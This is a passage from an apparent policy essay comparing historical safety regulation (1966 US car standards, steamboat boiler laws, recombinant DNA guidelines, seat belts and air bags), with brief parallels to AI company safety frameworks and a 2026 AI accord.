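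Lawmakers may copy existing practice simply because it is available. The 1966 Act gave the government less than five months to issue its first car standards and required it to base them on existing standards. Federal officials had recently written 17 requirements for the government's own cars. According to Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer*, the manufacturers' association had already persuaded those officials to soften the requirements. The industry therefore influenced the standards, although GM, the largest company, had long resisted having any.

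### Who writes the rules

The people who write a rule tend to choose remedies they understand. The recombinant DNA guidelines relied on sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, tools familiar to biologists. Reactor engineers concentrated more on broken pipes, whose effects they could try to calculate, than on confused operators. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, because biologists with similar training disagreed about how strict the guidelines should be, as reactor engineers did about emergency cooling.

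In the car industry, GM's engineers had access to much the same research as Ford's and drew the opposite conclusion. But expertise does help explain one gap in the American standards. The Cornell researchers had studied car occupants, and for decades the standards mostly protected occupants. The government did not propose a crash test for pedestrian head injuries until 2024. *Pedestrian Safety and Vehicle Regulatory Capture* (Lewis, 2026) puts more of the blame on corporate influence over regulators.

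A group that has to reach agreement also tends to drop whatever would divide it. The Asilomar organizers kept patents, weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the 2026 White House accord on AI did not specify what auditors must test. But the organizers may have left out weapons because of the biological weapons treaty, and the accord may be vague because President Trump opposed binding rules, whether or not the companies disagreed. This explanation also applies less to legislation, since a majority in Congress can overrule objectors, as it did with the railroads.

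When designers or managers write the rules, operators often get the blame. Railroads, for example, spent almost nothing by telling brakemen to guide the coupling link with a stick. But many union members also blamed injured men, and Congress, not the boatbuilders, threatened careless steamboat crews with hard labor in 1838. Blaming the operator can also be reasonable. Newspapers and judges before the 1920s blamed drivers because they could see that a driver had hit a child, not because they were protecting carmakers.

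### Rules that someone can check

A rule works better if someone can tell when a company has broken it. The 1838 steamboat law asked inspectors for an opinion, while the 1852 law required them to test each boiler at a set pressure, and only the 1852 law had a measurable effect. Many AI companies' frameworks are closer to the 1838 law, because the company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. Numerical limits also need to be checkable. The Pentagon's 1968 limits on the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion were precise, but no test or accident record could confirm that a weapon met them.

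Seat belts show how much the choice of what to check can matter. Regulators could easily check whether a new car had belts, but in the early 1980s only about one in seven drivers wore them. The government had in effect required 1974 models to have a device that kept the car from starting until the people in front buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement that year. *Highway madness!* (2017), a doctoral thesis, finds that working-class white men in particular saw compulsory safety as a loss of freedom. New York passed the first state law requiring belt use in 1984, and other states followed. About nine in ten people in front seats now wear belts.

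The number of lives the 1966 Act saved is harder to estimate. Deaths per mile fell about 4 percent a year from 1964 to 1983, but they had already been falling about 3.5 percent a year from 1940 to 1962. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that people in safer cars drove less carefully, which canceled the benefit and put pedestrians in more danger. Most later studies have found a smaller effect. The government's traffic safety agency estimates that safety equipment saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. But the agency was evaluating its own work, and the total includes equipment that carmakers installed before any rule required it.

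Compliance with a safety norm can also be easy to check even when the norm's benefit is unknown. Officials can count how many owners bring in a recalled car for repair, but McDonald (2009) found in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* that nobody knew whether the recall program was worth its cost.

The 1966 Act required standards in "objective terms", which gave companies a way to challenge vague ones. In 1972 a federal court sent back a rule that would have led to air bags, because the government had not described the crash-test dummy precisely enough for every laboratory to get the same result. The dispute helped delay air bags, which did not become compulsory in all new cars until the 1998 models.

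A precise test can also steer engineers toward the wrong design. *Designing to the Test* (2015), by the historian Lee Vinsel, examines how federal performance standards shaped American cars after 1966. For years, the main air bag test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30-mile-an-hour crash. A bag had to inflate very forcefully to pass. By the mid-1990s, air bags had killed dozens of people, many of them children and small women, some in minor crashes. In 1997 the government changed the test so that carmakers could install less forceful bags.
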